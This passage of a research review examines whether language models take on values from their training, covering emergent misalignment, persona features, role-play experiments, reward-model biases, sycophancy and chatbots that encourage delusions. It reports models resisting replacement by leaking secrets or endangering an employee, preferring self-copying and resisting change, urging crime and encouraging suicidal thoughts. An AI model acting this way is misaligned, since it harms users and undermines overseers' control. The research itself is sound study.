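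Li, Wichers and colleagues used a harder test, in which each model managed a company's email, received information that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment discussed why fear of being shut down distorts judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas. One model took a harmful action in 68% of cases without the training, and in 5% after training on text about the spec and then on short conversations that followed it. A second model's rate fell from 54% to 7%. Neither kind of training alone reduced the rates nearly as much.

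This is the best evidence so far that reading can affect what a model does in a demanding situation, and it suggests why Korbak and colleagues found so little effect. Their models read about good conduct, but later training never gave them examples of it. The benefit of reading may also shrink when developers supply many examples. After training on up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, one of the models behaved almost perfectly with or without the reading, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

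Later training can also remove the effect. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study of animal compassion, the advantage from the documents disappeared after training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. A value that disappears this quickly under unrelated training is shallow. However, the study used only about five million tokens and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* were trained on roughly a thousand times as much text and kept most of their advantage through more than two million conversations.

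It remains unclear whether reading early in training has a more lasting effect than reading late. Early exposure had a large advantage in the experiment with first-person reflections described in the first section, but only a small one in Tice and colleagues' experiment. There, after post-training, models that had read about good AIs throughout training chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that had read about them only in the last 1%. The reflections experiment tested models on dilemmas unlike anything in the documents, while Tice and colleagues tested them on scenarios that the documents described. Perhaps a model can learn an expected answer at any stage, but needs longer exposure to extend a value to situations it has not read about.

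## Experiments that train an existing model to play or predict someone

Most of the models in the previous section had not yet been made into assistants, so they had no usual character for the documents to displace. A finished chatbot does have one, so training it to speak as somebody else, or to predict somebody's choices, is closer to sending an adult with settled views to live among strangers. Researchers can also examine the learner before and after the training, which nobody did with Evans-Pritchard.

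### Playing people from the past

A chatbot told to be Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model that talks this way also represents such claims as true. They used 15 historical characters: ten real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli and Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed and another 120 on similar topics that the character would have known to be false.

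They changed the models in five ways. The smallest change was a prompt describing the character. Another was to start the conversation with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without giving the name. They also tried fine-tuning, which here meant training the model further on 300 questions with answers in character. The fourth method was character training, a longer kind of post-training that aims to give a model a stable set of traits and values. For comparison, they trained other models on bad medical advice, with no historical character involved, which made those models broadly misaligned.

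To look inside the models, they used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. They trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements and put its scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (probe score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

A typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. If the statement about the ether scored 0.10 before training and 0.15 after, it would have moved 0.05 toward "true".

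They also tested behaviour. They put a false claim into the model's side of the conversation, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by it. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model reasoned from it. The main results are for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights.

| How the researchers trained the model | Movement of false claims toward "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
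|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models answered in character 98% of the time when asked who they were or where they were born. Yet they usually gave up the character's false beliefs at the first challenge, often while still speaking as the character. Models with only a prompt or a list of facts gave them up even more readily. Similarly, Evans-Pritchard explained the moving light as witchcraft and then as burning grass.

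Politeness probably doesn't explain why the fine-tuned Darwin gave way, though his prompt described him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. The fine-tuned models defended 65% of the true statements their characters would have accepted, and gave way much more often when the claim was false. They therefore seem to have kept using what they had learned about the world before fine-tuning.

Character training had a stronger effect than fine-tuning. Besides defending old errors, the character-trained models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. A smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, showed a weaker version of the same pattern, defending false beliefs 17% of the time after fine-tuning and 42% after character training.

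### How far the three results can be compared

The 0.12 figure for character training measures something slightly different from the other two, namely how much further the character's false beliefs moved than false claims the character would have rejected. It comes from one layer of the network, and a later layer gave 0.20. For fine-tuning alone, the same difference at the later layer was close to zero, so the two methods still differ.

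The misaligned models faced different statements. The 0.28 is an average for two kinds of claim, denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The 56% covers 13 kinds, including harmless errors such as calling the Atlantic the largest ocean. These errors moved only 0.01 toward "true", but the misaligned models defended them at high rates too. This may be partly because training made the models less likely to back down in general, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they defended true statements less often than false ones.

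The researchers tested the fine-tuned and character-trained models with a prompt telling them whom to play, which is the most important limit on what these experiments show about default dispositions. The misaligned models had no such prompt, so their results are better evidence of how they behave by default.

The historical statements also concern facts rather than values, so a model could come to represent the ether as real without caring about anything Darwin cared about. The probe is an uncertain measure even of belief, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly track how plausible a sentence sounds. Probe scores did have some connection with behaviour. Among the fine-tuned characters, the defence rate rose from about 7% for statements with fairly low scores to 27% for those with fairly high ones.

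### What character training does

To character-train Llama as Darwin, the researchers first wrote a short constitution describing his voice and outlook. A second model answered questions while following the constitution. The researchers then trained Llama to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, and finally fine-tuned it on descriptions of itself that it had written as Darwin.

Fine-tuning on examples makes in-character answers more likely, while the preference step also directly trains the model away from its old way of answering. The self-descriptions resemble the first-person reflections that Minder and colleagues put into pretraining. Either the preference step or the self-descriptions could explain why character training had a deeper effect than training on 300 examples of Darwin's conversation. The amount of training could also explain some of the difference. It doesn't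 seem to explain why emergent misalignment shifted the probe's readings more, because equal amounts of simpler character training still shifted them less.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, come closer to measuring values. They trained eight open models on pairs of responses from existing training data, rewarding whichever response expressed a chosen value. They did this for 15 values, including empathy, honesty and deception. The models then wrote essays, raps and other texts about 212 political topics, and another model listed the values each text expressed.

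Training on one value made models express related values too, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on good values also made models handle unsafe requests more safely. But training on any value, good or bad, made models sound more human and made them validate and flatter users more. A developer who trains a model to be curious may therefore also make it somewhat more flattering. The researchers measured what the models wrote, and did not check whether a model would keep to a value when someone argued against it.

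Training a model on descriptions of itself can also change the preferences it states. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), some models trained this way were more likely to reject changes to themselves and to approve of copying themselves. The models only answered questions about imagined situations, and the study did not test whether the preferences affected their actions.

### Emergent misalignment

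Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training set as 6,000 requests for help with Python, answered with code that contained security flaws. After this training, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including recommendations to enslave humans. A model trained on secure code did not give such answers.

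Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect without code, by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

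The rates depend on the model and on how strictly researchers grade the answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers and asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers in the same fields. The Llama model that Sturgeon and colleagues trained to be misaligned gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time. Even these models usually answer like ordinary assistants, so the training only partly changed their default behavior.

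*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the change to an erosion of the model's safety training. If that were the only cause, a model without safety training should change little. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before the experiment, it was misaligned in a few narrow ways, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After training on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary version after the same training.

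They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it gave the model no malicious text to copy. The model still became misaligned, and it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. This suggests that the training brought out a character the network could already play.

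### When the user asks for the bad behaviour

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same kind of insecure code, except that the user asked for it for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports that this produced no broad misalignment.

The persona update described earlier would explain this, since a decent assistant would supply such code too. A less psychological explanation is that the network may learn to misbehave in both cases but connect the behaviour to the educational wording, and so show it only when that wording is present. Adding the educational wording to the usual test questions would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the wording of the request limits how far the bad behaviour spreads. Researchers have tried to use this as a defence called inoculation prompting, in which the training examples explicitly ask for the fault that the developer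 doesn't want the model to adopt.

This result is more useful for the analogy with fieldworkers than the misalignment itself is. Bad behaviour in ordinary text usually comes with context that explains it. A murderer's lines appear in a novel that has introduced him as a murderer, and a fraudster's letter may appear in a report of his trial. A network that learns to predict such passages is in much the same position as the model whose users asked for insecure code. It can learn to write as a murderer without learning that the writer of a text without such context is likely to be a murderer.

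### Can ordinary text about villains convert a model?

Vetter and colleagues tested this more directly. They first identified features of a model's internal activity that cause misaligned answers, then searched a million web pages for the ones that activated these features most strongly. They found descriptions of fictional villains, stories about domination, and sarcastic or angry opinion posts.

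Other models tidied up the pages and wrote a suitable user question for each, so that the page became the chatbot's answer. Fine-tuning on up to 1,000 of these pairs did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and in that case about a third of all the answers were incoherent. GPT-4o-mini also wrote new questions and answers, using the same pages only as inspiration. Fine-tuning on these new pairs produced up to 11% misaligned answers, and most of the rest were coherent. New pairs inspired by random pages had a smaller effect.

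The content of the pages therefore mattered, but people's own writing did not convert the models. Human text might still be able to, because a long web page is an odd reply to a question, and the models may have become incoherent before they could learn anything else from it. Nobody has run the test with answers that people wrote for the purpose. Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary human-written data and found broad misalignment only when the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

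Vetter and colleagues suggest that the artificial answers work because they attach a character from pretraining to the role of the assistant. On this account, however long a model has been able to predict a villain well, it changes only when training gives the villain the assistant's role.

The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that training on insecure code had made misaligned. After they trained it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it had nothing to do with programming. Sturgeon's misaligned models defended many of their claims in conversation. These were different models, but the two results suggest that a model can defend a view in argument and still lose it in further training.

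### Character traits inside the network

Researchers can look for a change of character without relying on what a model says about itself. One method uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in plain language. A program collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and compares the network's activity while it produces them:

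persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the network's activity as it writes:

new activity = old activity + α × persona vector

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. Researchers can also measure how far the activity points along the vector without changing it, for example to detect that fine-tuning has made a model more flattering. Such directions appear very early in pretraining, as described in the first section.

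Wang and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with a misaligned model and looking for what had changed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at a time. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, and identified the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

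The most powerful feature, called the toxic persona feature, is the pattern mentioned earlier that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. It became more active when as little as 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model's answers still looked normal. Several of the other features represent sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

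Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. Strengthening just one of them made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, a higher share than fine-tuning had produced. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. This is good evidence that representations of bad characters help to cause emergent misalignment. It is weaker evidence that they are the only cause, because the method used in these studies can only find features that existed before fine-tuning and would have missed anything new that training created.

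### How firmly the Assistant holds its place

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the characters a model can play to see where the Assistant stands among them. They had three open models play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a demon, and answer 240 questions in each. They then averaged the network's activity for each role and for the model's normal behaviour as the Assistant. The assistant axis is the Assistant's average minus the average of the other roles.

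In all three models, characters differed mainly in how close they were to the Assistant. Consultants and reviewers were near it, while ghosts and bards were far away. Steering two base models toward the Assistant made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants or other helpful people.

Post-training holds a model only loosely to the Assistant persona. Models told to adopt a harmful persona gave harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, compared with less than 5% when asked the same questions without the persona. Models also moved away from the Assistant without anyone trying to trick them, especially when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Requests about code or editing kept models close to the Assistant.

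This movement differs from conversion in that it can be fast and easily reversed. Lu and colleagues found that a model's place on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, and much less on its previous position. Luhrmann's magicians changed slowly, as each ritual altered how they saw the next event. A chatbot can move a long way in one reply and return in the next because the conversation doesn't change its weights.

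A model far from the Assistant is not always dangerous either. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon was more willing to help with harmful requests. Limiting how far the network's activity could stray along the axis cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without making the models noticeably less capable.

### A whole person from a few clues

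Training data can lead a model to take on a character that the data doesn't describe. Sturgeon and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on old-fashioned bird names began to behave like someone living in the nineteenth century. Other researchers have caused emergent misalignment by training models on data about unusual aesthetic preferences. Owain Evans of Truthful AI lists another study in which models learned to cheat on harmless tasks and then misbehaved more widely.

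Facts in the prompt can have a similar effect. Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama harmless details from a character's life without saying whose life it was. Llama almost never identified itself as the character when given four facts, but did so 25% of the time with ten and about half the time with 32. The rate rose to 80–100% for famous characters but stayed at zero for some obscure ones.

The facts were equally available for everyone, so the difference must come from what the model had already learned in pretraining. It had been trained on a great deal of text about Darwin, so it could fill in the rest of him from a few details, but it could fill in much less about someone obscure. The model seems to draw on an existing picture of the person. An anthropologist who learns ten facts about a stranger has to work out the rest by living near him, which would give any effect on her own values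 time to develop.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that does not seem to describe any character. Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed anything that visibly referred to the trait, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model also became fonder of owls.

The trait passes mainly between models that started from the same weights. Learning to copy the first model's numbers moves the second model's weights toward those of the first, and when the two started out alike, this also gives the second model the owl preference. If they started out different, corresponding weights have different effects in each network, so the second model picks up little or none of the preference.

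People and language models do not start from the same weights, so this mechanism can't carry a writer's hidden values into a model trained on her writing. It also probably doesn't explain the artificial villains in Vetter's experiment, because Google's Gemma models were trained on answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It matters more when companies train new models on text from older versions.

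### Training a model to predict human choices

None of these experiments trains a model simply to forecast what other people will do, but *Centaur*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), comes close. The researchers collected 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, and wrote each participant's session out as text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, apparently the base version, on these transcripts. The loss counted only the participants' choices, so the model learned to predict those and not the experimenter's instructions.

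Centaur's average loss on participants who were not in its training data was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. This means that on a typical trial it gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, up from 56%. The improvement was larger for choices between money now and more money later, the kind that Garvert and colleagues used, where the typical probability rose from about 48%, no better than chance, to 65%.

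Centaur also became more like people when it made the choices itself. On CogBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models, it behaved more like the average person than the original Llama did on all ten measures. At first sight, this looks like preference contagion.

But in these tests Centaur was still completing transcripts of experiments, much like those it had trained on. The result shows that Centaur became better at imitating participants, but not what it would do outside an experiment. Centaur also apparently began as a base model, so it had no established Assistant whose preferences could change. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the related objection that a model that matches human choices well may not work as human minds do.

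Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested chatbots, which do have usual preferences, on a moral question. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in traits such as age, drinking and number of dependants. The chatbots mostly agreed with people about age and drinking but not about dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. The chatbots' choices also varied much less than people's. People chose against the majority 17% of the time, and GPT-4o only 3%.

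Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions brought models' choices closer to people's and made the models express indecision more often, though they still did not match how unsure people were. This study is more relevant than Centaur because it measured moral choices before and after training. However, it tested the models on the same kidney task they had trained on. It remains unknown whether they would also weigh dependants differently when advising a user about a will.

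Training can change a chatbot's choices in new cases of the same kind. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two levels of caution about risk. On choices that were not in the training data, the model matched both targets closely, scoring 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045 in one case. The researchers set the targets, so the model was learning a rule for its own choices rather than learning to predict a person.

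Even a clear change on such tasks might not mean much for a model's general behaviour. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, measured 54 models' attitudes to risk in several ways. Some questions offered a choice between a gamble and a sure payment. Others came from standard surveys that ask people how willing they are to take risks. The researchers also had the models advise people on real dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career.

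The models' choices between gambles did not predict how risky their advice was, but their survey answers did. People showed a similar pattern. So a model might become more patient with imaginary money after predicting patient people, yet give the same advice as before about spending savings.

The most direct test of the analogy would measure a chatbot's own choices and advice before and after training it only to forecast what particular people will choose. A search found no such study. Both times, researchers would have to ask what the chatbot itself prefers, using a different format from the forecasts and giving it no character to play. They would train some copies of the chatbot to predict generous people and others to predict selfish people. A third group would learn an equally difficult pattern with no person behind it, like the dots on a graph that Garvert and colleagues used. If the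 first two groups' own answers moved in opposite directions and the third group's did not change, prediction would have changed a model that already had preferences of its own. Researchers could then challenge the new answers, and ask again after some unrelated training, to see whether the change lasted.

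## Measured values of finished models compared with those of people

Without a direct test of that kind, the remaining evidence comes from models that have finished training. This is like meeting the anthropologist only after she has come home. If she divides her fish the village way, she may have learned that in the village or from her parents. If prediction pulls a learner's values toward those of the people it models, the values of finished language models should partly resemble those of the people in their data. Researchers have looked for this resemblance by comparing models with each other and with people.

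### What reward models inherit

People can't rate every answer a model gives during post-training, so developers collect a limited number of human choices between pairs of responses and train a reward model to imitate them. A reward model is a network that gives each response a single score, which should be higher the more raters would like the response. Developers usually make one by further training an existing language model, so it may keep some leanings from pretraining.

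Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. They wrote 54 prompts asking for the greatest or the worst thing ever in one word, and had each reward model score many possible answers. Psychologists had already sorted these words into lists of agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", which concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", which concern relationships with others.

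The Llama-based reward models scored agency words higher as answers to the "greatest thing" questions than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models scored communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (about 0.4 standard deviations). They reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models weren't just giving high scores to words that were common in their training data. But the two families don't have opposite values, since communion words outnumbered agency words in the ten highest-scoring answers for both. On average, those answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

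Lists of moral words gave less consistent results. The same model family ranked words for authority, loyalty and sanctity higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a tendency to favor those words than a value.

Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma language models gave to the words, even straight after pretraining. They also searched the vocabulary that the two families share, scoring each token by how differently the two models treated it:

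score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability Gemma gives the token and q is the probability Llama gives it. If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and Llama gives it 0.2, the score is 0.4 × (−1.10), or −0.44. A token that both models are very unlikely to write scores close to zero, even if one model gives it a thousand times the probability that the other does. In 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, "Freedom" always scored higher than "Love", and the gap mostly grew with size.

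Training on more human preferences reduced the difference. When the researchers trained their own reward models on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen, another open family, leaned even further toward communion and still differed from the other two after roughly 100,000 pairs. Another group's reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may have preserved its leanings too.

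This is some of the best evidence from finished models that learning to predict text affects how a network evaluates things. A reward model no longer predicts text and plays no character, yet it tended to give high scores to the words its base model had predicted as answers. However, nobody compared either family with the people who wrote its training text. Meta has not released the text it used for Llama 3.1, so outsiders can't check whether the people who wrote it wrote more about freedom. One-word answers are also a limited measure of values.

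### Honesty against kindness

A friend has baked a terrible cake and asks how it tasted. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models situations like this from an earlier experiment on people. The speaker privately gives the cake between one and five stars, then chooses among eight remarks. The researchers inferred what the speaker cares about from a formula:

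value of a remark = a × information + b × kindness + c × presentation

Information is how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, and kindness is how good it makes the listener feel. Presentation is how clearly it shows the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights a, b and c are the values the researchers tried to measure.

People who wanted to be both honest and kind often called a one-star cake "not amazing". Those told only to be informative still wanted to seem about as kind as honest. They scored 0.49 on a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). Chatbots given the same goals moved much further toward one end of the scale. By this measure, an instruction changes a chatbot's balance of values more than a person's.

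In another experiment, Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on two sets of preferences with two training methods, making eight combinations. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Models trained on a set designed to reward truthfulness gave more weight to information than models trained on one that emphasised harmlessness. But with either set, the Qwen models gave more weight to information and less to presentation than the Llama models did.

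In their 2025 summary for Harvard's Kempner Institute, *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian describe this as a persistent effect of the base model and its pretraining data. The experiment can't show that pretraining is responsible, because both models had already been through their companies' instruction training. With one of the training methods, the starting model made little difference to the measured weight on seeming honest, which ended up at around 0.7 on the same scale for all the models.

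### Good predictors and their assistants

Post-training also removes some of the resemblance to people that pretraining produces. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured how much probability various models gave to what each participant did. In almost every direct comparison, a base model predicted people better than the assistant made from it.

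The average differences were small (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason), but they have grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

The base model predicts people best, but it has no usual character. The assistant made from it does have one, and that character fits people less well. Learning to predict people is therefore not enough to make a model act like them by default, and developers can improve one while reducing the other.

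But the study measured predictions of behaviour, and behaviour can become less human without any change in values. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. People make systematic mistakes in reasoning, and developers train assistants to avoid them. An assistant may solve a puzzle that most people get wrong and still agree with them about greed. Post-trained models also tend to spread their probability over fewer answers, which is a poor match for the variation in people's answers. This can't fully explain the gap, because the models' single most likely answers also matched people's choices less often.

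Further training can also make a model more like people. Centaur, the model trained on transcripts of experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new kinds of experiment (0.28 standard deviations).

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes how post-training similarly moves a model's writing away from ordinary human text and toward a recognisable assistant style.

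### Human values on request

Finished chatbots can still answer questionnaires much as people with particular values would. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, tend to go together. Opposite values conflict, so people who care a great deal about power tend to care less about the welfare of others. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven models to imagine being someone who strongly held one of these values, then asked them more than five million questions in total from psychological questionnaires.

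The answers reproduced the circle, with a similarity to human results of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The prompted models also linked values to behaviour, such as which charities someone would support, in ways similar to how people do.

This is evidence of knowledge and the ability to act on it, because the prompt told each model what to value. The match may also be partly due to wording, since the prompts and questionnaires describe the values in similar terms. The study made little use of the models' unprompted answers. About half of people have no single dominant value, and the researchers tried several ways of representing them in a simulated population. Using models without a value prompt for this group gave the best average match, but the score was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for spreading the group evenly across the ten values, which is too small a difference to suggest that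 a chatbot's default resembles an ordinary person.

This kind of role-play has a limit. Binz and colleagues found that telling models a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details barely changed how well the models predicted that person's choices. A model can evidently capture how values go together in a population without being able to predict one member's choices from a short description.

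### Values in real conversations

The values a chatbot expresses when people bring it their own problems are better evidence of its defaults than its answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analyses 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a task with no single right answer. The conversations were split evenly across three Claude models and 20 languages. A program used Claude to record which of 339 values Claude expressed in each conversation. The list condensed more than 3,000 values from *Values in the Wild* (2025), an earlier study of Claude conversations. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together.

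The researchers found that Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and the most rigour in English and Russian. These differences remained after they adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Someone who asks for comments on a business plan in Hindi might therefore end up with a higher opinion of the plan than someone who asks in Russian.

We would expect differences like these if a model took on the values of the people who wrote its training text in each language. But the study did not measure those people's values. Claude may instead be following each language's rules of politeness, or Anthropic's training may instil the intended values less effectively in languages with less data. Anthropic says it does not yet know what causes the differences.

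The models also differed from each other. Opus 4.7 more often warned users of risks and criticised their work, while Sonnet 4.6 was more encouraging. Anthropic thinks its decisions about character training probably contribute to these differences.

All these differences are small compared with the variation between conversations, of which the four main contrasts together account for only 15%. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that a Claude model assigned the labels and that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias. If that model labels ordinary courtesy in Hindi as warmth, part of the difference comes from the labelling.

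### Chatbots that encourage delusions

Critics of the idea that chatbots inherit human values point to conversations in which chatbots did serious harm. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an August 2025 page from If Anyone Builds It, collects press reports of chatbots telling users that they were messiahs or had discovered the secrets of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares use such cases to argue that knowing what is good doesn't make a system do it. They add that nobody should give power to a man who knowingly treated his friends this way, however pleasant he usually was. They also argue that chatbots fail in ways that people usually don't, so we shouldn't expect them to have acquired human feelings such as empathy.

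One of its examples is Allan Brooks, who became delusional while talking to a chatbot and recovered partly by consulting another, which quickly recognised that the first one's claims were baseless. The *New York Times* later found that the second chatbot could behave like the first. So a chatbot's first response to a story may be a poor guide to how it will respond late in a long conversation about it.

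*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models show several kinds of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false beliefs. The researchers used conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm. They gave each model a real conversation up to a certain message and had it write the next reply, which another model judged. The rate was 32% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for the later GPT-4o, 16% for GPT-5.4 and 64% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so these are not everyday rates.

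Responses generally got worse in longer conversations. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the share of responses that failed to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%.

All these models learned from huge amounts of human text, yet the rate varied threefold among one company's products. Later training and other decisions by developers must therefore matter a great deal, so these failures are weak evidence about what the models learned in pretraining. GPT-5.4's lower rate is equally weak evidence that it learned kindness from human text.

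*If Anyone Builds It* predicted that companies would suppress this behavior without fixing its cause. The lower rate for GPT-5.4 is consistent with that prediction, but also with a real improvement. Flattery in the same conversations fell less sharply, from 36% for GPT-4o to about 21%. It would help to know whether models that stop endorsing delusions also become more honest in situations that newspapers haven't covered.

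People are often hypocritical too, and they often flatter friends who need to hear the truth. The argument that models don't inherit people's values is stronger where chatbots flatter much more than people do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) also found that chatbots were highly flattering and exaggerated users' importance in conversations with people who reported harm.

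In the study of 11 models, participants rated flattering responses as better and trusted the flattering model more, which suggests why chatbots flatter people excessively. Text mostly records how people treat one another, but a chatbot trained on such ratings learns how people like to be treated. Its excessive flattery may therefore come from human preferences without resembling how people ordinarily behave.

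### When the flattery appears

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, has become a test case for finding which stage of training produces a trait. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it in three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. In one test, they gave the models requests for advice and stories of personal conflicts, then counted how often a model validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a questionable assumption.

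| Model | Base model | After training on examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Most of the increase came when developers trained the models on example responses. Across this and two other tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of data may contribute more to sycophancy than raters' preferences do. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly reports that training on examples usually establishes a model's values in general and that preference training rarely changes them.

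*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) instead examines how preference training can strengthen agreement with users. The two accounts are compatible because more advanced chatbots that had been through preference training wrote many of the examples in the open models' training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the open models could have picked up raters' taste for flattery from these examples.

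Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy have different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models. In one test, the prompt included someone's claim that a particular answer was right. Every base model already gave such claims more weight when they came from a professor than from an unreliable source. In the other test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or another answer. Base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped them more often than its base model.

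A good predictor of text should defer to professors, because professors in text are usually right about their subjects. Giving way to an objection that comes with no argument seems instead to be a habit of the Assistant. Yang and colleagues did find that base models abandoned correct answers under pressure in 59% to 78% of cases, but the objections in their study escalated to include arguments and citations. Yao and colleagues also point out that a model may change its answer because it was unsure of it, and base models are less sure than the assistants made from them.

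### Text, raters and developers

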